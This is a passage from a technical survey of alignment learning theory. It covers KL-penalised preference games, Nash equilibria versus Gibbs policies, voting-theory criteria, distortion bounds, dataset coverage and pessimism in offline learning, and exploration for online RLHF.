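At β = 1, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the judge's odds, and at β = 0.5, by the square of the judge's odds. A response that π0 never writes still has probability zero. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards are between 0 and 1, every other response has a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under π0.

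Xiong and colleagues illustrate the effect of β with points in a plane. Their π0 consists of several clusters, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. The Gibbs policy shifts the clusters to the right, and a smaller β shifts them further, until little of the original structure remains.

### A game between two policies

Without a reward, a response has no score of its own. It has only a win rate, which depends on the opponent. For two policies, the win rate is

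P*(π1≻π2) = Σ Σ π1(a) π2(b) P(a≻b).

Munos and colleagues proposed treating the opponent as a second player, under the name Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Ye and colleagues analyse the version with the KL penalty:

J(π1, π2) = P*(π1≻π2) − β KL(π1‖π0) + β KL(π2‖π0).

The first player chooses π1 to maximize J, and the second chooses π2 to minimize it. The last term has a plus sign, so it penalizes the second player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

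The win rate is linear in each policy and the KL divergence is convex, so J is concave in π1 and convex in π2. By the minimax theorem, the highest J the first player can guarantee then equals the lowest J the second player can guarantee. This common number, v, is the value of the game. Swapping the two policies turns J into 1 − J, because the win rates sum to one and the penalties change sign. Therefore v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

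Let π* be a policy that guarantees the first player at least 1/2. By the same symmetry, a second player who uses π* holds every opponent to at most 1/2, so the pair (π*, π*) is an equilibrium. Lee and colleagues use the fact that the value remains 1/2 when an estimate replaces the true preferences, or when another strongly convex penalty replaces the KL divergence. They trace penalised equilibria to the "quantal response equilibria" that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in economics in 1995.

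The form of π* follows from the Gibbs policy. Against an opponent who plays π*, the first player maximises

Σ π(a) P(a≻π*) − β KL(π‖π0),

plus a term that the first player cannot affect. This is the penalised reward objective from before, with the win rate against π* as the reward. Since π* is itself a best choice here,

π*(a) = π0(a) exp( P(a≻π*)/β ) / Z*,

where Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Wu and colleagues derive the same equation. It is a fixed point and not a formula, since π* appears on both sides: changing the policy changes every response's win rate, which changes the policy again.

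The shortfall formula for the Gibbs policy also carries over, and it proves that the equilibrium is unique. Any policy π scores

J(π, π*) = 1/2 − β KL(π‖π*)

against π*. Every policy other than π* scores less than 1/2, so no other policy can secure the value of the game. Without the penalty, uniqueness can fail. If two responses tie at 50% and beat all others, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

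### Best response and duality gap

The best response to a policy π is the opponent's policy that does best against it. By the same argument as before, this policy gives each response a probability proportional to π0(a) exp( P(a≻π)/β ), whichever player is responding. The equilibrium policy π* is its own best response.

Ye and colleagues write J(π, †) for the first player's score when the second player best-responds. The shortfall 1/2 − J(π, †) is the gap that their theorems bound by ε. The duality gap adds up what an opponent can gain in either seat:

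gap(π) = J(†, π) − J(π, †).

The two halves are equal by symmetry, so the duality gap is twice the shortfall. Lee and colleagues call the shortfall alone the "dual gap", so their results must be doubled when comparing them with results stated for the duality gap.

A small gap also means that the policy is close to the equilibrium. The best response to a policy π lowers its value at least as much as π* does, so the gap is at least β KL(π‖π*). This bound weakens as β shrinks, and with a very weak penalty a policy can have almost no gap and still differ considerably from π*.

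### Solving the cycle

In the 0.8 cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Suppose π0 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β = 1. Against π0, A wins 56% of the time, B 35% and C 59%. Multiplying each π0 probability by the exponential of the win rate and rescaling gives the best response to π0, which is 0.634, 0.257 and 0.109. After a few repeats, each using win rates against the latest policy, the probabilities settle at about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

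Against this equilibrium, A, B and C have win rates of 54%, 34% and 61%. C has the highest because the policy mostly answers A, which C beats. C is still the rarest response because a strong penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that rarely produces it. In this example, π0 is already close to optimal, with a duality gap of 0.009.

A weaker penalty gives the preferences more influence:

| β | A | B | C |
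|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are equal, so the Gibbs policy is π0 at every value of β.

Repeated substitution converges to the equilibrium at β = 1 but spirals away from it at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty requires a more careful self-play algorithm.

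### Two targets for the same judge

The Gibbs policy and the equilibrium differ even when Bradley-Terry holds. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, where A's reward is 2 higher than B's, π0 gives them equal probability, and β = 0.5. The Gibbs policy's odds of choosing A over B are exp(2/0.5), or about 55 to 1, so it chooses A 98% of the time.

In the game, the reward gap affects the equilibrium only through the probability that A beats B, which is σ(2) = 0.88. With two responses, A's win rate against any policy exceeds B's by P(A≻B) − 1/2, here 0.38. The equilibrium odds of A over B are exp(0.38/0.5), about 2.1 to 1, so the equilibrium policy chooses A only 68% of the time. Even if A always beat B, the difference in win rates would be only 0.5, and the policy would choose A 73% of the time. The Gibbs policy can choose A with probability arbitrarily close to 1, because rewards can differ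 by any amount.

Part of the difference comes from scale. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for small reward gaps the game with weight β acts like the reward problem with weight 4β. In the two-response example, lowering the game's β to about 0.095 would raise the equilibrium to 98%.

With more than two responses, retuning β is not enough to make the two targets match. Suppose three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the policy almost always gives the first. Their win rates against it are about 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02. The Gibbs policy depends on the rewards, so the steps from first to second and from second to third are equal. In the game, which uses the win rates, the first step is almost four times as large as the second. Under Bradley-Terry, a higher reward means a higher win rate against any opponent, so both targets still rank the responses in the same order by their probability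 relative to π0. If a single response has the highest reward, both also concentrate on it as β approaches zero.

A different payoff makes the targets coincide. Replace P(a≻b) in the game with the log-odds, log [ P(a≻b)/P(b≻a) ]. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds equal r*(a) − r*(b), and the game becomes

( E[r*(a)] − β KL(π1‖π0) ) − ( E[r*(b)] − β KL(π2‖π0) ),

where a comes from π1 and b from π2. Each player's policy now appears in only one bracket. The game splits into two copies of the penalised reward problem, and both players choose the Gibbs policy whatever the other does. Ye and colleagues point this out and add that they use P* as the payoff "mostly for historical reasons", since their analysis would need only slight changes for log-odds.

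The log-odds game also works for cyclic preferences. In the 0.8 cycle, it multiplies every advantage by about 4.6, so at β = 1 the equilibrium moves further from π0, to about 0.62, 0.18 and 0.20. Its drawback is that it is sensitive to pairs where one response almost always wins. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.01 to the ordinary payoff but 2.3 to the log-odds, and a learner would need many comparisons to tell those rates apart.

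### The von Neumann winner

The unpenalised equilibrium predates its use in language models. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) studies contextual bandits in which the learner picks two actions and finds out only which one wins. Earlier work on such duels usually aimed for the Condorcet winner, an action that beats every other action more than half the time. A cycle has no Condorcet winner, and Dudík and colleagues thought that assuming one exists was a strong and often unrealistic assumption.

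They proposed the von Neumann winner instead, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. The minimax argument above, with β = 0, shows that one always exists. In the 0.8 cycle, it picks each response with probability one third, and every response wins exactly half the time against it. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that one of their learning methods ran two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, an early form of self-play. In voting theory, the same solution is known as maximal lotteries, from a 1984 paper by Peter Fishburn.

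The KL penalty weakens this guarantee. In the cycle at β = 1, the equilibrium loses 61% of the time to an opponent who always answers C. The equilibrium still scores higher once the penalty is included, because always answering C has a KL divergence of 2.3 from π0, and the resulting penalty far outweighs the opponent's extra wins. A user comparing the answers would still prefer the opponent's more often, because the penalty isn't visible in the answers.

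Part of the guarantee remains. Since π* scores at least 1/2 against every opponent,

P*(π*≻π) ≥ 1/2 − β [ KL(π‖π0) − KL(π*‖π0) ].

The regularised equilibrium therefore beats or ties every policy that is no further from π0 than it is. It can lose to policies further away, but by at most β times the extra divergence.

### Should the equilibrium be the target?

The equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat, may not be the one users want. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the equilibrium against standards from voting theory. It studies games without a KL penalty whose payoff is Ψ(P(a≻b)) for some function Ψ. The ordinary game has Ψ(t) = t, and the log-odds game has Ψ(t) = log [ t/(1 − t) ]. The paper assumes that no two responses tie.

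Their weakest standard requires the game's solution to be the Condorcet winner alone whenever one exists. They prove that a game meets this standard if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below. An estimate of the preferences can therefore get the size of every majority wrong and still meet the standard, as long as it has the right winner in each pair and gives exactly 1/2 for a response compared with itself.

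When there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside the group. If D loses to all three responses in the A, B, C cycle, the Smith set is {A, B, C}. A game is Smith consistent if its equilibria never use a response outside this set. For any Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if

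Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

Both the ordinary and the log-odds payoff satisfy these conditions. To see why the conditions suffice, suppose a policy sometimes answers from outside the Smith set. An opponent can play only the policy's answers from inside the set, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The policy's answers from inside the set then tie with the opponent on average, and its other answers lose, so the policy scores below the value of the game. If all the policy's answers are outside the set, any member of the Smith set beats it.

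The first condition matters in practice because, as Shi and colleagues note, several preference models in use don't guarantee that their outputs for the two orders of a pair sum to one. Suppose A, B and C form the 0.8 cycle and D loses to each of them 51% to 49%. Suppose also that a preference model gets every probability right except that it outputs 0.1 where the true value is 0.2. Under this model, A, B and C each score (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.47 against an even mixture of the three, while D scores 0.49. The first player's only equilibrium policy is then to answer D every time, although D loses to every other response. Averaging the model's output for one order with 1 minus its output for the other restores the condition and removes this failure.

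The KL penalty limits what the theorem implies for trained policies. A regularised equilibrium gives some probability to every response π0 can generate, so it is strictly Smith consistent only if the Smith set contains all of those responses. A bare majority also has little effect on the policy at β = 0.1, where a response that wins 49% of the time against the policy gets about 90% as much weight, relative to π0, as one that wins 50%.

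### Matching the spread of opinion

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, an unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response. Shi and colleagues consider preference matching, a standard that avoids this. Under Bradley-Terry, its target probability for a response a is exp(r*(a)) / Σ exp(r*(b)), which reproduces the 51 to 49 split in this example.

They prove that no payoff matrix of a broad kind has the target as its unique equilibrium for every target that gives all responses positive probability. In these matrices, every response has the same fixed payoff against itself, and the payoff of a against b is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Neither the fixed payoff nor the function may depend on the target or on the number of responses. Under Bradley-Terry, this result rules out every smooth Ψ, because the judge's win rates depend only on those ratios.

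If the equilibrium is unique, the target policy π must earn the same payoff against every response. In their proof, Shi and colleagues move a little probability from one response to another and require the payoffs to stay equal. No payoff function meets this requirement for every target unless it depends on the number of responses, n, which is enormous and unknown for a language model. If that dependence is allowed, one solution sets the payoff of response a against a different response b to −π(b)/π(a), and the payoff of a response against itself to n − 1.

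The impossibility result doesn't apply to penalised games. With β = 1 and a uniform π0, the Gibbs policy and the equilibrium of the log-odds game both match preferences exactly. The ordinary payoff also comes close when there are only two responses. With β = 1/4 and a uniform π0, a response preferred 51% of the time gets a probability of 51%, and one preferred 90% of the time gets 83%. In practice, π0 is not uniform over all possible texts, so a trained policy would combine the judge's preferences with the reference model's probabilities.

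Matching makes sense for questions of taste, but on a question of fact it would give a wrong answer as often as labellers prefer one.

### The case from average satisfaction

A stronger defence of the equilibrium is based on how satisfied users are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers a to b with probability σ(s(u(a) − u(b))), where s sets how reliably users choose the response they like more. (The paper writes s as β, but it is not the KL weight.) Each user therefore follows Bradley-Terry, but the pooled preferences need not, as with the three groups of labellers earlier.

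Their measure is distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. The best achievable policy is one chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, under the same limit on KL divergence from π0. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for every population, reference policy, KL limit and choice of which pairs to compare, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

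(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

If people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99% of comparisons, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The equilibrium then provides at least about 43% of the best possible average utility.

The proof uses the equilibrium's defining property. Let π† be the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The equilibrium beats or ties it, so its average win rate against π† is at least 1/2. A high win rate has to reflect some utility, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. Losing by a given amount of utility also has a minimum cost in wins, set by the sigmoid's average slope between 0 and s. Writing ℓ for that average slope and U for average utility, Gölz and colleagues obtain

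0 ≤ (1/4) U(π*) − ℓ U(π†), with ℓ = ( σ(s) − 1/2 )/s,

and so U(π†)/U(π*) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound above. The result also covers the game with a penalty instead of a limit. There, the equilibrium competes with every policy that lies no further from π0 than it does, which is the same group it is certain to beat or tie.

No method can improve on this bound if each user provides one comparison and there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues show this with a population in which either response in any pair is equally likely to win. A small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values that response at 0 and all the others slightly above 0. With s = 4.6 and a minority of 4%, the minority's response has an average utility of 0.040 and every other response has about 0.017, but the comparison data cannot identify which is better.

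Reward-based RLHF has a much worse guarantee. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in s, and it has no bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, where comparisons with C vastly outnumber those between A and B. Suppose s = 4.6, 4% of users value only B, at 1, and the rest value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. B then beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit dominated by these comparisons gives B a higher reward than A. If π0 almost never writes C, the KL limit effectively restricts the policy to A and B, and maximising reward favours B. But A has about five times B's average utility and beats B 70% of the time. The equilibrium depends on this direct comparison, so it favours A.

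This failure requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those π0 writes. In online training they usually come from policies near π0, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when they come from π0 itself. They know it can exceed the equilibrium's bound, because for large s it can approach s while the bound approaches s/2. This comparison between RLHF and the equilibrium also concerns worst cases. If all users share the same utilities, the pooled preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and reward-based training recovers those utilities and achieves the best possible average utility. The equilibrium may not achieve it, since it maximises wins rather than utility.

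A high average can also hide poor results for some users. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies group-level guarantees.

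## What can be learned from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, increasing the number of comparisons n helps only if the dataset contains relevant responses. For example, a million comparisons between formal answers give little information about how the judge would rate a joke. Offline guarantees therefore need a measure of the dataset's coverage.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose a policy μ wrote the responses in the dataset. The density ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x) compares how often another policy, π, gives response a with how often μ does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, average this ratio over π's own responses to get a coverage coefficient:

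C(π) = E[ π(a|x) / μ(a|x) ], with a drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 if π equals μ. If π always gives the same response, it is 2 when μ gives that response half the time, and a million when μ gives it once in a million. Some papers use the largest ratio instead of the average.

Density ratios do not account for similarities between responses. A less demanding measure of coverage is how large a candidate function's error on π's responses can be relative to its error on the data. The data cover π if every candidate that fits them well is also reasonably accurate on π's responses, even if the data contain none of those exact responses.

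A guarantee needs only single-policy coverage if n depends on the coverage coefficient of the one policy the learner aims to match, and all-policy coverage if n depends on the largest coefficient of any candidate policy.

### How optimisation exploits errors

The obvious offline method is to fit a reward by maximum likelihood and then compute its Gibbs policy. Let r̂ be the fitted reward and π̂ its Gibbs policy. Xiong and colleagues show that, for any policy π in the class,

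J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[ r* − r̂ ] + E_π̂[ r̂ − r* ] − β E[ KL(π‖π̂) ].

The first term is the amount by which the fit undervalues π, and it is small if the data cover π. The second is the amount by which the fit overvalues the responses of π̂. It is harder to control because π̂ favours responses that r̂ rates highly, including those that r̂ overrates. The same data also determine r̂ and π̂, so error bounds for a policy chosen in advance don't apply to π̂.

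Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. With n = 1,000 comparisons, π0 generates A with probability 1/2, B and C with probability 1/2,000 each, and D otherwise. Two candidate reward functions both assign 0.5 to A and 0 to D. The true one assigns 1 to B and 0 to C, and the false one reverses these. If π0 generates all the responses, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. In that case, both functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the false one. The table shows the resulting Gibbs policy.

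| β | Probability of A | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Always answering A would earn 0.5, and π0 earns 0.25. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to π0, while a weak one lets it optimize a reward for which there is no evidence. In this example β = 0.1 is a reasonable compromise, but Huang and colleagues give a more complex example in which no β works well for DPO.

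### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner assigns each policy the lowest value consistent with the data. In the four-response example, both candidates remain possible, so a policy that mostly answers C might earn almost nothing, whereas A earns 0.5 under either. At β = 0.05, the pessimistic policy answers A 99.8% of the time.

Ye and colleagues apply this idea to general preferences. Their algorithm has three steps:

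1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate P whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the n comparisons, total at most log(N/δ). With high probability this confidence set contains P*.
3. Choose the policy π̂ with the highest penalised win rate when both the opponent and the preference function are the worst possible, with the latter restricted to the confidence set.

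With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies

J(π*, π*) − J(π̂, †) ≤ 4 √( 2 C log(N/δ) / n ).

The left-hand side is the shortfall from equilibrium, N is again the number of candidates, and C is the coverage coefficient

C = max ( E[ P(π*≻π2) − P̂(π*≻π2) ] )² / E[ ( P(a¹≻a²) − P̂(a¹≻a²) )² ],

where the maximum runs over all opponents π2 and all candidates P. The numerator is the squared error in the target policy's win rate against π2, and the denominator is the average squared error on the data. For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, a gap of 0.01 takes 5.4 million comparisons. If C is 100, it takes 538 million.

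The proof shows what pessimism achieves. Let V(π) be the true value J(π, †) and V₋(π) the pessimistic value. If the confidence set contains P*, then V₋ is never higher than V. Since π̂ maximises V₋,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V₋(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V₋(π*).

The right-hand side does not contain π̂, so errors on the learned policy's responses no longer matter, and the only remaining error is the undervaluation of the target.

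For Bradley-Terry preferences, Xiong and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward. They call the algorithm offline Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF). The reward is linear in d known features φ(x, a), and the uncertainty about a response is

Γ(x, a) = √( (φ(x, a) − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x, a) − ν) ), with Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, λ is a small positive constant, and ν is a reference point, needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. If the pairs in the data differ equally in all d directions, the uncertainty along each direction is about √(d/n). If no pair differs along some direction, the uncertainty along it stays at 1/√λ no matter how large n becomes.

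One version of the algorithm penalises each response, using the reward r̂ − bΓ. The other penalises the uncertainty of the policy's average features and satisfies, for any policy π in the class,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b × ( uncertainty of π's average features ).

The width b is of order √( (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ), where B is the largest allowed size of the reward's weight vector and γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)). The factor 1/γ grows from about 5 at B = 1 to about 150 at B = 5, because a wider range of rewards includes pairs in which one response has a much higher reward than the other, and the labels for those pairs provide little information about the size of the gap.

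If ν is the average feature vector of π0, the bound is zero for π = π0, so the learned policy is never worse than π0, however poor the data. Penalising each response gives a looser bound but is easier to implement, because PPO can use the penalised reward directly.

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the distance from π0 instead. Their method, χPO, changes DPO's loss to penalise the density ratio itself as well as its logarithm. With rewards between 0 and R, the ideal policy's ratio to π0 grows only like 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. When the data come from π0, matching the reward of a policy π to within ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to C(π)/ε², although the constant is exponential in R. In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally at the usual settings. After four passes over the data at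 β = 0.005, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 0.5%.

### Covering every opponent

Under Bradley-Terry, the data need to cover only the target policy. In the game, Ye and colleagues' coefficient takes a maximum over opponents, so the data must cover the target paired with every possible opponent. This condition is called unilateral coverage because one player stays at the equilibrium while the other deviates.

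Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences. They construct two problems, both without a KL penalty, that differ only in the true preference function. In both, the density ratio between an equilibrium policy and the data policy is at most 2, and the learner knows that the true function is one of two. Yet for every dataset size n and every algorithm, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the problems. Their payoff is 2P − 1, where P is the win probability, so a gap of 1/8 corresponds to 1/16 in win probability.

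A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between A and B, which tie, and the data policy writes each half the time. There is a third response, C, and two possible judges:

| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 50% | A wins 70% | C always wins |
| Second judge | 50% | C always wins | B wins 70% |

No opponent can beat a policy that always answers A under the first judge, or one that always answers B under the second. The data cover both policies with a ratio of 2, but the data look the same under either judge, so more comparisons of A with B would not help. A learner that answers A will lose to C every time if the second judge is the true one. The best hedge answers C 43% of the time and A and B 29% each, and under either judge some opponent still beats it 59% of the time.

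Neither judge is possible under Bradley-Terry. In that model, a tie between A and B means they have equal rewards, so C must do equally well against each. General preference models don't link pairs in this way, so the learner needs data on C even though neither target policy ever chooses it.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, with unilateral coverage, a self-play version of χPO achieves a duality gap that shrinks like 1/√n in this unpenalised game. It is enough for the data to cover some nearly best response to each policy well, even if they don't cover every opponent.

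### Fast rates without pessimism

Two later papers drop pessimism and still obtain a faster rate, with n proportional to 1/ε. Both fit the preferences and compute the equilibrium of the fitted game. The KL penalty makes this possible because a small error in the fit moves the penalised optimum only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of that movement. If the error shrinks like 1/√n, the loss therefore shrinks like 1/n.

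Wu and colleagues assume that the data cover the reference policy. Their coefficient C is the largest value of π0(a¹)π0(a²)/(μ¹(a¹)μ²(a²)), where μ¹ and μ² are the distributions of the two responses in the data. It equals 1 if π0 wrote both. For Bradley-Terry preferences, an ε-optimal policy takes

n ≥ (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) C log(N/δ)/ε,

and for general preferences it takes

n ≥ (8/β) [ exp(2/β) + (4/β²) exp(8/β) ] C log(N/δ)/ε.

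The exponential factors arise because every possible optimum has probabilities within a factor of exp(1/β) of those of π0. Data that cover π0 therefore cover every relevant policy to some degree, and the exponential factors account for the difference in coverage.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, avoid the exponential factor by assuming unilateral coverage. They fit the payoffs by least squares and show that

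duality gap ≤ constant × (1/β + 1/β³) C_uni log(N/δ)/n,

where C_uni bounds how much an error on the data can grow when one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy at all. Their main step is a stability result. The payoffs of the two players always sum to zero, so when the fitted game is compared with the true one, the errors on pairs where both players leave the equilibrium cancel. The distance between the fitted and true equilibria then depends only on errors where one player keeps to the equilibrium, which are the errors that unilateral coverage controls. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/n rate to games with several steps under the same kind of coverage.

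| Result | Preferences | Data must cover | n grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Bradley-Terry, linear reward | the target | 1/ε² |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | Bradley-Terry | the target | 1/ε² |
| Ye and colleagues | general | the target against every opponent | 1/ε² |
| Wu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | π0 | exp(2/β)/(βε) |
| Wu and colleagues | general | π0 | exp(8/β)/(β³ε) |
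| Zhang and colleagues | general | the target against every opponent | (1/β + 1/β³)/ε |

Neither fast result contradicts the impossibility theorem. Zhang and colleagues assume unilateral coverage, which the theorem's examples lack. Wu and colleagues assume what they call single-policy coverage, but the covered policy is π0, not the equilibrium, and their game has a KL penalty. In the example with two judges, suppose π0 is the policy that wrote the data. It never writes C, so an opponent who used C would incur an infinite penalty. That leaves A and B, which tie, so the equilibrium is π0 under both judges. As β approaches zero, opponents can use responses that π0 writes very rarely without incurring a large penalty, and the factor exp(8/β) grows without limit, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

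The exponential factor also matters in practice. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the general-preference bound of Wu and colleagues is 160 million comparisons at β = 1 and about 3 × 10⁴² at β = 0.1. When π0 wrote the data, the coverage coefficient in the proof of Ye and colleagues is at most exp(2/β), because it only has to cover opponents that are best responses to π*. At β = 0.1, their bound is then smaller despite its slower rate, unless ε is below about 10⁻²⁹. The factor in *Beyond Pessimism* is only about 1,000 at β = 0.1, but C_uni may be very large because it must also cover opponents that use responses that rarely appear in the data.

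### Why DPO needs more coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using the same dataset under Bradley-Terry. DPO trains on the recorded responses alone. The other method, which the paper calls online RLHF, is the standard pipeline of a reward model and PPO. Neither method queries the judge again, so both are offline in the terms used earlier.

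Global coverage means that π(a|x)/π0(a|x) is at most some constant for every policy π. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of π0. DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is provably enough for the method with a reward model.

Their counterexample has three responses, and π0 generates only the first two. DPO treats β log [ π(a)/π0(a) ] as the reward of a, up to a constant. Suppose this implied reward is too low by 0.01 for both responses that π0 generates, which is a very good fit. At β = 0.1, each then has a probability exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 times what it should be. The remaining 10% goes to the third response. The dataset never contains that response, so the error does not affect the training loss. But the KL divergence from π0 is infinite, and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

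With a separate reward model, the optimiser measures the divergence on the policy's own samples, so it would detect the third response at once. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the divergence of the final policy is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues bound the gap in J by the product of a constant, the local coverage coefficient and the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the data. For DPO, they prove the same kind of bound with the global coefficient.

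The counterexample proves that a bad policy can fit the data well, but not that training would find it. A real language model also gives every response some positive probability, so the coverage coefficients are finite, though they may be very large. Even local coverage can be poor, because a policy with a moderate average divergence can have a very large density ratio on some responses. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that the KL penalty alone does not make single-policy coverage sufficient.

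Their experiments support the diagnosis. After DPO training on a summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 44.9 from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty measured on the model's own unlabelled samples reduced the divergence to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%.

### How far real policies move

The coverage coefficient C(π) is at least exp(KL(π‖μ)). Ye and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which the average density ratio between the trained policy and π0 rose above exp(25), about 70 billion, during RLHF. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can reach a ratio that high only when β is below 0.04, which makes the factor exp(8/β) in the general-preference theorem of Wu and colleagues more than 10⁸⁶.

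The shift is larger still when a different model writes the data, which is common with open datasets. In one such case, Gemma-7B-it wrote the responses for training Gemma-2B-it. Ye and colleagues measured a divergence of 456.4 between the two models on 15,000 prompts, which corresponds to a coefficient of at least 10¹⁹⁸.

Ye and colleagues infer that their own coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large too. This does not follow directly, because their coefficient measures errors in predicting preferences rather than differences in wording. Two models can phrase the same answer so differently that each would almost never produce the other's text, and a preference model may still evaluate both correctly. Nobody has measured how much this helps for a large network. The figures do rule out a useful guarantee from any theorem that relies on density ratios alone. These measurements led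 Ye and colleagues to turn to online training.

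## Choosing which responses to compare

Online training can fill the gaps in a dataset only if the new comparisons include the responses that matter. The simplest approach, passive sampling, draws both responses from the current policy and relies on its randomness for variety. Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and π0 writes the good one once in 10,000 samples. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy would write it 69% of the time, because exp(1/β) is about 22,000, but a learner that samples from π0 would need about 10,000 samples to see it once. With a smaller β, the Gibbs policy would often write good responses that are even rarer under π0, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially in 1/β, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes.

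### Optimism

Bandit algorithms usually solve this problem with optimism. The learner adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, larger for actions it has tried less, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose one action has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 100 tries and another 0.5 over four. With a bonus of 1/√n after n tries, the totals are 0.7 and 1.0, so the learner picks the second action. It earns high rewards if that action is good; otherwise, the next few tries lower the action's average and bonus, and the learner switches to another.

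Optimism is harder to apply to comparisons, because a label gives information only about the difference between two responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how it can fail in VPO, an earlier algorithm that uses optimistic estimates of how much better a response is than those of a fixed baseline policy. In the paper's example, response A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, π0 generates all three equally often, and the baseline mostly generates A. Suppose the first comparison is between B and C. As far as the learner knows, either could still be much better than A, so its new policy generates B and C and almost never A. VPO draws both responses from this policy, so it compares B with C again and learns nothing about A.

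With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The learner is uncertain about the responses it needs to learn about, but it learns slowly because it compares them with the wrong alternatives.

### The main policy and the enhancer

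Both Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues generate the two responses with different policies. The main policy, which the developer will eventually use, is the best policy under the current estimate, with no exploration bonus. They choose the second policy, the enhancer, to produce responses whose comparison with the main policy's is most uncertain under that estimate.

The guarantees apply only to the main policy, so the enhancer can generate poor responses as long as they are informative. Separating the two policies also keeps the uncertainty term out of the main policy's optimisation, which Ye and colleagues found important when they made a practical version of the algorithm.

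### Measuring uncertainty

When the reward is linear in d known features, uncertainty has an explicit formula. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. As in the offline algorithm, the learner keeps the matrix Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ, which sums over past comparisons. The uncertainty about a new pair is

u(z) = √( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z ),

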